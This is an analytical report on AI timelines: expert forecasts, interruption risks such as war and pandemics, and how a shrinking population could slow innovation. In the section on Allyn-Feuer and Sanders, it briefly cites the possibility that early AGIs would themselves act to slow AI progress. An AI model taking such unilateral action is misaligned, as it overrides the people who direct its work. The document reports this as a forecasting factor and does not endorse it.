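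The group's dates have also shifted back and forth. Its *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 treated 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous programming. By January 2026 the group had moved that milestone to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Ten months later it was back at 2027. We can't tell from forecasts this unstable whether the wait is one year or ten, but they all fall far short of a century.

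Others also expect very little further delay. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five. In total, about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 4% thought it could never be built. The sample is small and the definition is looser than LEAP's: AGI had to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training. In November, the defence news site Defense One published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), which reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might come as early as 2027.

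### How recent forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have recently been mostly too cautious about AI progress, so their record gives little reason to dismiss these forecasts as overexcited. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate.

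Todd, a writer on AI and careers, acknowledged his own forecasting mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most forecasters expected lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The forecasts were furthest off on new mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

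This bears on the duration claim because the forecast of full automation in 2098 came from the same population that was so wrong about mathematics. It doesn't prove that the 2098 forecast is wrong by a similar factor, since mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can often check whether an answer is right, and the work isn't physical.

Todd's scorecard also covers economic growth and employment. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on either by now, and so far it has had none. At the end of 2025, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks, which was more than the 4% most people had expected but not enough to transform work.

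Accuracy over a year or two is also a poor way to choose between long-range views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what AI would achieve in 2025, with those who gave later dates ahead by a margin too small to mean much. Both groups roughly anticipated the test scores but disagreed about what the scores meant.

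### The case for several more decades

That disagreement is the basis of the best current argument for a long wait. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AI is still decades away from the most ambitious milestones. People who share his view can accept every forecast of rising test scores, but they doubt that tests are a good proxy for everything human workers do. A test comes with a clear question, clean information and someone to mark the answer, all of which an office manager lacks on most days.

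Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said in the article Antena 3 carried that forecasters had been pushing their dates back as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was. He also said that the real world has enormous inertia. Many of those forecasters have presumably changed their minds again since, but his point about inertia doesn't depend on the dates, and he would have predicted the lack of effects on employment.

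Current methods may also prove insufficient. According to Playtech, 52% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, and nobody can plan when a discovery will happen. But 66% of the same people thought AGI was already here or at most five years away. At least 18% of the sample must therefore hold both views, which implies that they think the necessary breakthrough is coming soon or has already happened.

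Physical work is a stronger reason to expect decades. LEAP's definition leaves it out, but HLMI and full automation of labour both include it. To replace plumbers, a system that can prove theorems would still need a body that can fit a boiler and costs less than a plumber. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who apply a strict cost test, put the chance that AI passes it by 2043 at under 1%. The mathematics results don't weaken their case on robots or cost.

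Economists' forecasts seem to support the same conclusion, but they predict employment rather than what machines will be able to do. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist in one study expects 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. With slow AI progress, the median forecast is 59.2%. People might go on working long after machines could do their jobs, because customers prefer them, the law requires them, or the robots are all being used for other work.

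These arguments make a wait of twenty or thirty years quite plausible for the more demanding definitions of advanced AI, but they don't easily support a wait of a century. Anyone who predicts a century has to assume that the methods that recently solved the problems that tests measure won't work on the problems they miss, and that AI will give human researchers little help with those remaining problems for another three or four generations.

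### Who still expects a century

The answer depends on how advanced AI is defined. If it means AI that does nearly all intellectual work, only a minority now think it needs another century. The typical LEAP expert gives a 20% chance that the panel won't agree AGI has arrived by 2100, which includes the chance that it never arrives. Hanson's date of 2150 falls well within that 20%. He can point to the long history of AI booms that came to nothing, but the extrapolation that once supported his date no longer does.

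HLMI is a more demanding standard, but the median forecast for it was 2042 in the latest survey and less than fifty years away in every survey in the series.

Full automation of labour is the only milestone for which a wait of close to a century is still a mainstream expectation. In a December 2024 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2098, which leaves half of the probability after that year but is still far short of two centuries. In the same survey, they estimated that AI was three decades away from first solving a great open problem in mathematics.

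## How the risk of interruption changes a forecast

The best-known AI timelines, such as those from surveys and the AI Futures Project, estimate when advanced AI would arrive if research continued more or less undisturbed. The effect of a possible interruption on these forecasts ranges from slight to large, depending mainly on how long the work will take.

### What forecasters assume

In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when high-level machine intelligence would exist and told them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues used the same words in their 2023 survey, then shortened the condition to "if science continues undisrupted" in the abstract of the journal version of their paper.

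AI Impacts didn't say what counts as a major negative disruption. A world war presumably would count, but a deep recession or a five-year ban on large AI systems might not. Two researchers who expect the same future could therefore give different dates.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an earlier survey, from the early 2010s, that used identical wording to ask respondents to assume undisturbed science. Half of them gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean answer was 2081, because some people chose far later years from a menu that ran to the year 5000. Assuming undisturbed science makes little difference to an answer of 2040, but for an answer of 2500 it rules out nearly five centuries of possible disasters.

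The AI Futures Project sets a different condition. When Lifland and colleagues predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they were "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group had settled on this approach only three months earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had not made clear whether they were predicting what would happen or what was technically possible. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of them had not. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

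That is a sensible way to study the technology, but the forecasters are campaigning for the event they exclude. The November post that predicted 2027 also called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they wanted the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". If they succeed, AI will arrive later than 2027, but their conditional forecast could still have been right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and he also notes that timelines get longer if companies or governments act together to slow down.

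A forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, reasonably argues that people who model AI timelines may leave out wars and other outside shocks, but should say so and should estimate the chance of any shock that is fairly likely.

### Adding the risk back in

The simplest way to include interruption is to assume a constant annual hazard rate, h. The research base then has a chance of about 1 − h of lasting one year and (1 − h)² of lasting two. Its chance of lasting T years is very close to e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718.

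If the risk of interruption were 0.5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of no interruption would be 97.5% over 5 years, 90% over 20 years and 47% over 150 years. If advanced AI needs exactly 5, 20 or 150 more years of research, and any interruption is permanent, these are also the chances that anyone ever builds it.

Real forecasts spread HLMI's arrival over many possible dates, so the probability of each date has to be multiplied by the chance that research lasts until then. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, which was 24 years away. With a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, research has an 89% chance of lasting 24 years, and multiplying 50% by 89% gives 44%. That is slightly too low, because HLMI might arrive well before 2047, and research would then face fewer years of risk. If the arrivals before 2047 came after 12 years on average, the risk of interruption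 at this hazard rate would lower the forecast by only about three percentage points, to about 47%.

How much the necessity claim matters therefore depends on the duration claim. Whether AI research could survive the end of industrial society affects the outcome only if society fails before the work is finished. The chance of that is 2.5% if the work needs five more years and 53% if it needs 150.

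Hanson's distinction between small steps and large jumps also affects the forecast. With his average wait of 200 years and a hazard rate of 0.5%, research has a 37% chance of lasting long enough if AI has to come in small steps. If AI could instead arrive in a single leap, it and the interruption each have a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, so AI has a 50% chance of coming first. More generally, if AI has a constant chance a of arriving each year and the hazard rate is h, AI comes first with probability a/(a + h). Someone who shares Hanson's belief in small steps should therefore worry more about interruption than someone who expects a single breakthrough.

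A constant hazard rate is a simplification. If the risk varies from year to year, a forecaster can replace hT with the sum of the yearly rates. Estimating those rates is much harder. Industrial society has lasted roughly 250 years without a permanent global collapse, but this doesn't rule out a collapse risk of 0.5% a year, because at that rate it would still have a 29% chance of lasting 250 years.

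### Delays and permanent failures

The formula e^(−hT) gives the chance of eventual success only if an interruption ends the attempt permanently. A war might wreck chip factories but leave people able to rebuild them ten years later. Advanced AI would then arrive about ten years late, but the chance that it eventually arrives would hardly change.

Delays can be common without mattering much in the long run. Suppose a five-year delay happens once every 50 working years, on average. A project that needs 20 years of work would take 22 on average, and one that needs 150 would take 165, so both would take 10% longer. This assumes researchers can resume where they left off, which may not be true after a very long gap.

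Treating every shock as permanent would be misleading, as the forum post on Taiwan shows. It cites a betting market that gave a 22% chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, although the author thought the first figure a bit high. Those odds imply a hazard rate of more than 10% a year. At that rate, research would have practically no chance of lasting 150 years without an invasion. But an invasion would probably set AI research back some years, and need not end it.

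Delays matter far more in forecasts with a deadline. If the question is whether AI will exist by 2043, an arrival in 2046 counts as a failure.

### Ten steps before 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included the risk of interruptions in their forecast, which few detailed timelines do. They estimated a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043 in their entry to a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest's judges put the chance at between 10% and 45%.

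They divided the route to cheap, widely used AGI into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. The first five are technical:

- People invent the necessary algorithms (60%).
- They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans (40%).
- The cost of running it falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker (16%).
- Engineers develop cheap, capable robots and build them in quantity (60%).
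- Industry massively expands the production of chips and power (46%).

Multiplying these gives about 1.1%. The other five steps are interruptions the world has to avoid. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimated the chance of avoiding each in a forecast for 2100.

| Interruption avoided | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
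| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions | 95% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 72% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the chance of avoiding war, pandemics and depressions until 2043 at about 60%. Including the risks of regulation and AI-caused delay lowers that to 38%. The paper's overall forecast would be only 1.1% even if the world were certain to avoid all five, and these risks reduce it to 0.4%. The forecast is low mainly because of doubts about cost and engineering, so it isn't good evidence that AI research is fragile.

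War poses the largest risk of the three disasters. Six superforecasters gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended this at a constant rate to 36% over fifteen years, and combined it with other forecasts to reach a 40% chance of severe war by 2042. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline, which makes the chance of derailment by war 30%.

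They treated the other disasters similarly, putting the chance of a natural pandemic that delays AGI past the deadline at 5% and giving the same figure for an engineered one. They estimated a 10% chance of a depression within twenty years and assumed that half of all depressions would delay AGI past the deadline. "AI-caused delay" covers the possibility that early AGIs, which may be clever but expensive, will advise people to slow down or will themselves act to slow progress.

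These figures depend heavily on timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would most likely come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years could push it past 2043. They advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the chances of derailment. If the 60% chance of avoiding war, pandemics and depressions reflects a constant risk over twenty years, the chance of avoiding all three for five years is 88%.

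Extending the forecast from 2043 to 2100 adds 57 years that the world has to get through, yet it raises the chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics or depressions from 60% to 84%. The overall chance of transformative AGI rises from 0.4% to 41%. The longer deadline helps because most shocks only delay AGI, and by 2100 there would have been time to recover. A war in the 2030s might make AGI by 2043 impossible but make no difference to whether it exists in 2100.

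The 84% is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 0.23% a year over the 77 years from 2023. This is closer to a rate of permanent failure than any rate derived from the 2043 figures, though it still includes some late shocks that would only delay AGI past 2100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call their 2100 figures a reasonable guess and give little detailed support for them.

### Is multiplication a trick?

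Multiplying enough probabilities together gives a small number. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%, and at 80% each it is 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and consider two ways the method can go wrong.

A forecast built as a chain of required steps can overlook alternative routes. If AGI could transform the economy without robots, the robot step should not be in the chain. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" says its steps are general enough to cover many designs, and invites anyone who thinks a step is unnecessary to set its probability to 100%. It commits firmly only to the claim that AGI before 2043 will almost certainly run on electrically powered semiconductors.

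The other mistake is to forget that success at one step changes the odds at the next. In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than first thought, so his chance in the sixth should be above 50%.

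Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake. They assumed, for instance, that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. They also cite their 41% forecast for 2100 as proof that the method can produce high numbers. That forecast shows that multiplying probabilities need not give a tiny answer, but not that they chose the right conditional probabilities for 2043. In a world that already had cheap AGI, the AGI could greatly help with developing robots, so the 60% they give to that step may be too low.

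The objection is weaker when applied to the three disasters. Wars can cause depressions and spread disease, so a world that avoids a great war is more likely to avoid the other two. But the chance of avoiding all three can't exceed the 70% chance of avoiding war, so correcting for these links would raise the 60% figure to 70% at most.

### Risks that AI brings with it

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that approaching AGI would make war more likely. In their example, an American company is close to building AGI, and Russia's leader must decide how to respond. Cheap AI labour could destroy Russia's export markets, and its military power might soon be useless. The leader would have little time to react and little reason to trust a rival to share the gains. A nuclear, conventional, cyber or economic attack could then delay AGI by years.

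They say the approach of AGI substantially raised their estimate of the risk of war, but its effect on their final figure of 40% seems modest. Before adjusting for it, they leaned towards about 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war. The chance of at least one would be 37% if the two risks were independent and 30% if they overlapped completely, so the adjustment added between 3 and 10 points.

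Tabletop exercises run by the team behind AI 2027 give some idea of how such a crisis might go. Every game includes cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. Most games still end with somebody developing superintelligence. This is weak evidence, because people playing a game about an AI race already know that AI matters most. Real leaders may not notice this in time, or may fight over something else. The forum post on Taiwan argues that China might well invade for reasons unrelated to AI, before either side takes AGI seriously.

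The risk of an unrelated pandemic or war accumulates with every year of waiting, whereas the risk provoked by AI's approach comes mostly near the end, however long the wait. If the approach of AI has a chance b of ending the attempt, the overall chance of success is e^(−hT) × (1 − b). With a 0.5% annual hazard rate, a five-year wait and a 10% risk from the approach, the chance of success is 88%. Most of the remaining 12% comes from the approach.

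Short timelines therefore reduce the risk of interruption but don't remove it. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, there is little time for an unrelated disaster, and a reaction against AI becomes the most likely cause of an interruption. The group's forecasts exclude one form of that reaction, a deliberate slowdown.

### The wrong two per cent

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) appears to offer a ready-made hazard rate. Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether faster science does more good than harm, so he needed to estimate how long historical trends will remain a useful guide. He calls this period the current "epistemic regime" and gives the world a 98% chance of remaining in it each year.

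A 2% annual chance of leaving means a 67% chance that the regime lasts twenty years and only a 5% chance that it lasts 150. It would be a serious mistake to read these as the chances that AI research survives. Clancy counts transformative AI as one of the ways to leave the regime, and it makes up most of his estimate:

- 1.6% a year for transformative AI;
- 0.3% for a major economic break;
- 0.08% for human extinction from causes other than AI.

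The first figure comes from the same contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. Clancy converted the judges' range of 10% to 45% by 2043 into annual rates and chose one that implies a 27.5% chance by that year. Recent forecasts suggest that this rate is now much too low. It measures the chance that AI research succeeds, so using the full 2% as a hazard rate would wrongly count the arrival of AI as an event that prevents it.

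The economic break isn't clearly an interruption either. Clancy takes it from the economist Thomas Philippon, who found one large change in the productivity trend since the industrial revolution, in the 1930s. One break in about 300 years gives a chance of 0.3% a year. But the trend could change for the better, and research might do well afterwards.

To estimate the risk of extinction, Clancy starts with Toby Ord's one-in-six chance by 2100, subtracts the one-in-ten chance that Ord assigns to AI, and gets one in fifteen, or about 0.08% a year. This is too low as a hazard rate for AI research, because Clancy's definition of leaving the regime includes a nuclear war or climate disaster that causes civilisation to collapse, while his figure counts only disasters that kill everyone.

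He also derived a range of 0.05% to 0.7% a year from a forecasting tournament on existential risk, which he thought was probably too conservative. This range has the same problem, because it includes the probability forecasters gave to the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year, which some people expect transformative AI to cause.

The next table shows what these hazard rates would imply if every interruption were permanent. The 0.23% rate is derived from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast for 2100.

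| Annual hazard rate | 5 years | 20 years | 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (Clancy, extinction only) | 99.6% | 98% | 89% |
| 0.23% (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, disasters to 2100) | 99% | 96% | 71% |
| 0.5% (illustration) | 97.5% | 90% | 47% |
| 2% (Clancy, mostly the arrival of AI) | 90% | 67% | 5% |

Even at the mistaken rate of 2% a year, research has a 90% chance of continuing for five years. Over 150 years, that chance ranges from 47% to 89% at the three other rates, so someone who accepts the duration claim needs to know how likely a lasting interruption is. None of these rates includes a slow decline in the number of researchers or their funding, which could hold back AI without any single disaster.

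## What a shrinking population and economy would do to innovation

Research could decline without any disaster if each generation had fewer people to do it and a smaller economy to pay for it. Hanson predicts that innovation will pause for this reason. In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he calls the pause his default vision of the future and expects it to start in about forty years. He used to mock science fiction set centuries ahead in which technology had hardly changed, but now admits he was wrong to do so.

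### From fewer births to an innovation pause

Hanson's argument has four premises:

- The world finds innovations at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy.
- The size of the economy depends on the number of people.
- Women are having fewer children, so the population will peak in about thirty years and then fall.
- Governments probably won't raise fertility in time, since nearly every past culture that let it fall this low failed to reverse the trend.

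He therefore thinks innovation will "grind to a halt" until well after fertility rises again, plausibly many centuries later. He expects the recovery to come from insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. These groups will lose little by rejecting new technology when hardly any is being developed, and they may not be keen to restart research.

Hanson defends the link between innovation and the economy in an earlier Overcoming Bias post, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. People try the easiest and most rewarding innovations first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. But a richer world with better tools can search more effectively. Apart from rare jumps, growth has been roughly exponential, so these two effects must nearly cancel out. If either dominated, growth would have slowed or sped up. When the economy shrinks, the search gets weaker while the remaining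 innovations stay hard to find. If the economy fell to 40% of its peak, Hanson would expect at most 40% of the peak rate of innovation.

Hanson also expects a shrinking economy to lose economies of scale. Companies in a growing market pay high fixed costs, such as a new factory, to make each unit cheaper. In a shrinking market, such investments stop paying off. Engineers now replace complex systems from time to time, but they would instead keep patching them at rising cost, or abandon them. Hanson grants, though, that a smaller population would inherit more capital per person and suffer less congestion.

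A reader on Overcoming Bias objected that 40% of the peak rate is a slowdown, not a halt. Hanson replied by supposing that total innovation so far is proportional to everything the economy has ever produced. In a growing economy, recent output is a large share of that total, so the total keeps doubling. In a shrinking economy, the fraction added each year falls towards zero. The reader is right that some innovation would always continue, but on Hanson's assumption it would dwindle so quickly that even an infinite future would add only a limited amount.

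### How much innovation is left

Hanson calculates that amount in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* by imagining an economy that grows steadily to a peak and then shrinks steadily forever. He asks how many more years of growth would have produced as much as the whole decline.

Let output at the peak be 1 unit a year. If the economy keeps growing with doubling time D, its output over the next T years adds up to (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1). If it shrinks with halving time H, its output over all future time adds up to H/ln 2. The two totals are equal when 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, which gives

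T = D × log2(1 + H/D).

If the economy keeps halving in the same time it used to take to double, even an endless decline yields only as much innovation in total as one more doubling would have.

For D, Hanson uses 23.9 years, the world economy's average doubling time since 1980. He puts the peak at about 2054, thirty years after he was writing, and assumes that the economy will shrink as fast as the population. With thirty-year generations, a fertility rate of 1.05 children per woman halves the population every 30 years, and a rate of 1.48 halves it every 60. He gives 1.68 for a halving time of 120 years, which looks like a slip, because with replacement at 2.1 the figure should be about 1.77.

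| Halving time | Innovation after the peak | Including the 30 years before it | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth | 2082 |
| 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth | 2097 |
| 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth | 2116 |

These dates measure innovation rather than calendar time. A date of 2097 means that the declining world would eventually produce as much innovation as a steadily growing world would have produced by 2097, though it would take far longer. With a halving time of 60 years, about 28 of the 43 years' worth of innovation would come in the first 60 years after the peak, 8 or 9 in the next 60, and about 7 in all the centuries after that. A technology that a growing world would reach in 2094 would arrive in about 2230 in the declining one.

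Hanson says his method should overestimate the total, since a real economy would slow down before it peaked. One Overcoming Bias reader proposed a simpler count, which assumed that innovation depends on the number of people alive. The reader added up all the years people will live and got 150 years' worth of innovation at today's rate. A smooth decline would give 117 years' worth, still well above Hanson's 73. The gap is mainly because the reader assumed that a year of human life will always yield as much innovation as it does now, while in Hanson's formula each further step takes more work.

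### Jones's empty planet

The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reached a similar conclusion with a more careful model. He starts with three equations:

- Output = A^σ × N
- Growth rate of A = α × N^λ / A^β
- N = N₀ × e^(−ηt)

A is the stock of ideas and N is the number of people. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so output per person depends on the whole stock of ideas, and σ measures how strongly.

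The second equation describes how people find new ideas. The constant α sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, extra people partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. In the third equation, the population shrinks at the rate η.

When the population (N) grows, N^λ can rise as fast as A^β, where A is the stock of ideas, and growth can continue at a steady rate forever. When the population falls, N^λ shrinks while A^β keeps rising, so the ratio N^λ/A^β and the growth rate fall toward zero. Income per person rises to a ceiling and stays there as the population gradually vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

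To find the ceiling he needs a value for β, which he takes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper compares research effort in various industries, products and firms with the progress it produced, and finds that effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Chip makers needed more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of their chips as they had in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors was falling by about 6.8% a year, according to an earlier draft cited in The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate it halves roughly every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort every ten years to keep the same pace. The blog Nintil mentions a later study that used the same method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

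These results imply that β is about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4. With a β of 3, doubling the stock of ideas makes the next percentage gain eight times harder. Setting σ to 1, as Jones does, the ceiling on income per person is

(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

times its starting level, where g is its growth rate at the start. If income is growing by 1% a year when the population begins to shrink by 1% a year, it rises by another 60 to 90% and then stagnates. If ideas did not get harder to find, it would rise by 170%.

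We can convert Jones's results into Hanson's units by calculating how long the same rise would have taken at 1% growth a year.

| Population after the peak | β = 3, λ = 1 | β = 2, λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% a year | 46 years' worth in all | 65 years' worth in all |
| Falls 0.5% a year | 65 years' worth in all | 92 years' worth in all |
| Stays constant | No limit; 100 years' worth takes about 640 years | No limit; 100 years' worth takes about 320 years |

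A population that falls 1% a year halves in 69 years. Hanson's formula gives 47 years' worth of innovation for that halving time, close to the lower of Jones's figures. The match is partly luck, because Hanson ties innovation to total output and Jones ties it to the number of people, but their forecasts are broadly similar.

In the bottom row, a stable population of any size keeps producing new ideas in this model, but it takes several centuries to make a century's worth of progress. If advanced AI needed that much general progress, low population growth alone would delay it for a very long time, and a population decline would prevent it altogether.

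The stock of ideas would also approach its ceiling slowly. Jones gives 85 to 133 years for it to get halfway there, which fits a population shrinking by 0.5% a year. At the 1% annual decline used for his income figures, his formula gives 49 to 73 years.

### A point of no return

In the second half of the paper, Jones lets people choose how many children to have by dividing their time between making goods and raising children. Parents do not consider that a child might have ideas that benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. Jones sets the model's parameters so that the population falls by 0.5% a year, then asks what happens if society later switches to the best policy, perhaps by subsidising children.

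If an economy switches to the best policy early enough, its population eventually grows by 1.16% a year and its income per person by 0.43%, indefinitely. But if it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge relative to the number of people that one more child's ideas would add very little, so the policy maker has little reason to want more children than parents do.

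In Jones's model, reaching this point takes about 260 years if productivity growth starts at 2% a year. It is a point of no return only on one measure of what is best. People could still have larger families because they like children or because their religion encourages it.

Jones does not think better education could make up for a smaller population. Each generation would have to get more out of its schooling than the one before, forever, and he knows of no evidence that returns to education rise in that way. In an interview for *Baby Bust* (Gilson, 2022), he said it is hard to imagine one highly educated person making up for a billion people who include an Einstein and an Edison.

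He doesn't present this as a forecast. He told Gilson that stagnation was "not right around the corner" and that living standards in his model never fall. They would fall if people also forgot old ideas at a steady rate, as seems to have happened in Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years. He also lists AI among the things that could prove the model wrong, since it might find ideas in place of the missing people. A newer model, in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), also makes population growth the fundamental driver of long-run growth, but in one case technological progress compensates for a shrinking population.

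### When the population will peak

When Hanson guessed that the population would peak in the 2050s, that was an early date. The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) projects that it will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. But the UN has been moving towards Hanson's view. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* reports that UN demographers put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

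*Terra Incognita* (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) goes further, concluding that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself, something that "has never happened before, not in wars or pandemics". It puts the world's replacement rate at about 2.20 children per woman, higher than the usual 2.1 because more children die young in poor countries. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick project that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). That is almost exactly the date Hanson's argument requires. The population keeps growing until then because large generations born when birth rates were higher are now reaching the age when people have children, as *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* (Economics Observatory) explains.

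Their case rests on where births are falling. They fitted a statistical model to data from 236 countries since 1950. The part of the trend that countries share peaked in 1978, so what lowers fertility now is specific to each country. That local trend is downward in 219 of the countries, and it is not levelling off in any. Fertility is falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries, which demographers had counted on to keep the world average up. In recent data from 37 countries, births were 9.3% below the UN's projections.

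China's population has also fallen short of the UN's 2024 projection, by 9.6 million so far, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026). The consultancy doesn't expect the UN to adopt its own low-birth scenario, in which world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053, but the scenario is a good guide to how fast an early decline would be. The population falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, an average of about 0.5% a year, which is slower than any of Hanson's three cases.

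The decline would probably speed up later. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to stay near 1 in East Asia and around 1.2 in Latin America, and think it might hold near 1.5 in northern Europe. Only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. These figures are compatible with Hanson's halving time of 60 years, or even a shorter one. They acknowledge that little is known, because no society has experienced fertility this low before, and say AI could change everything.

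Nobody can reliably predict what people born in 2060 will want, though each year forecasters who follow others' predictions consider an early population peak more likely. Whether the population halves every 60 years depends on the choices of people born in 2060 and their children.

### Fewer people, more researchers?

The economy need not shrink as soon as the population does. If the population halves every 60 years, it falls by about 1.15% a year, so total output still rises if output per person grows faster than that. In Jones's model, the economy keeps growing for about four decades after the population peaks if income per person initially grows by 1% a year and the population falls by 0.5% a year. Hanson accepts that the economy might peak later than the population, but doubts that this changes his answer much.

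The number of researchers also doesn't have to fall with the population, because only a small share of people do research and that share can grow. If the population fell by 1% a year, the share would have to double over 70 years to keep the number of researchers constant, which seems feasible. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on the talent the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from inventing. Many people in these groups could become researchers even while the total population falls.

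This can't go on forever, because a share can't exceed 100%. The same blog cites Jones's rough calculation that 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. One is rising education, which is temporary because people can't spend ever more of their lives at school. But a temporary source that lasts seventy years may be enough if advanced AI needs no longer than that. Even then, keeping the number of researchers constant only achieves the result in the bottom row of the table of Jones's results, where progress continues but keeps slowing.

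Some of Hanson's readers pointed out that world population may be the wrong measure, because most population growth is in poor countries that produce little new technology. This is a fair point, and Jones also says that what matters is the population of the countries that create ideas. But it does little to weaken Hanson's argument, because fertility in the United States, China and most of Europe has been below replacement for years.

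Another reader thought that better institutions could produce more innovation than today's do, even with a tenth of the population. Hanson replied, in effect, that companies and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. A third reader brought up the Black Death, which killed about half of Europe shortly before the Renaissance, but conceded that the Renaissance was not mainly technological. The plague is also a poor test because Europe's population recovered, whereas Hanson and Jones worry about a population that keeps falling.

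The best evidence against Hanson comes from *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026). It found that over seven decades of falling birth rates, countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in output per working-age adult, with no loss of total output. Those countries also had faster productivity growth and more patents for labour-saving technology. Acemoglu and his colleagues think a shortage of young workers pushes companies to invent and adopt machines. They checked this using differences in how many people each country lost in the Second World War. The results came from having fewer young people, rather than a smaller population as such.

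If Hanson's premises applied to each country separately, low-birth countries would have fallen behind, and they didn't. But a country can use ideas from anywhere, so South Korea can have very few children and still benefit from research in countries with many more people. The world's population grew fast during the seven decades studied, so Acemoglu and colleagues could not observe what happens when every country shrinks at once. MIT warns in its summary of the study that responses in the age of AI may differ from past ones.

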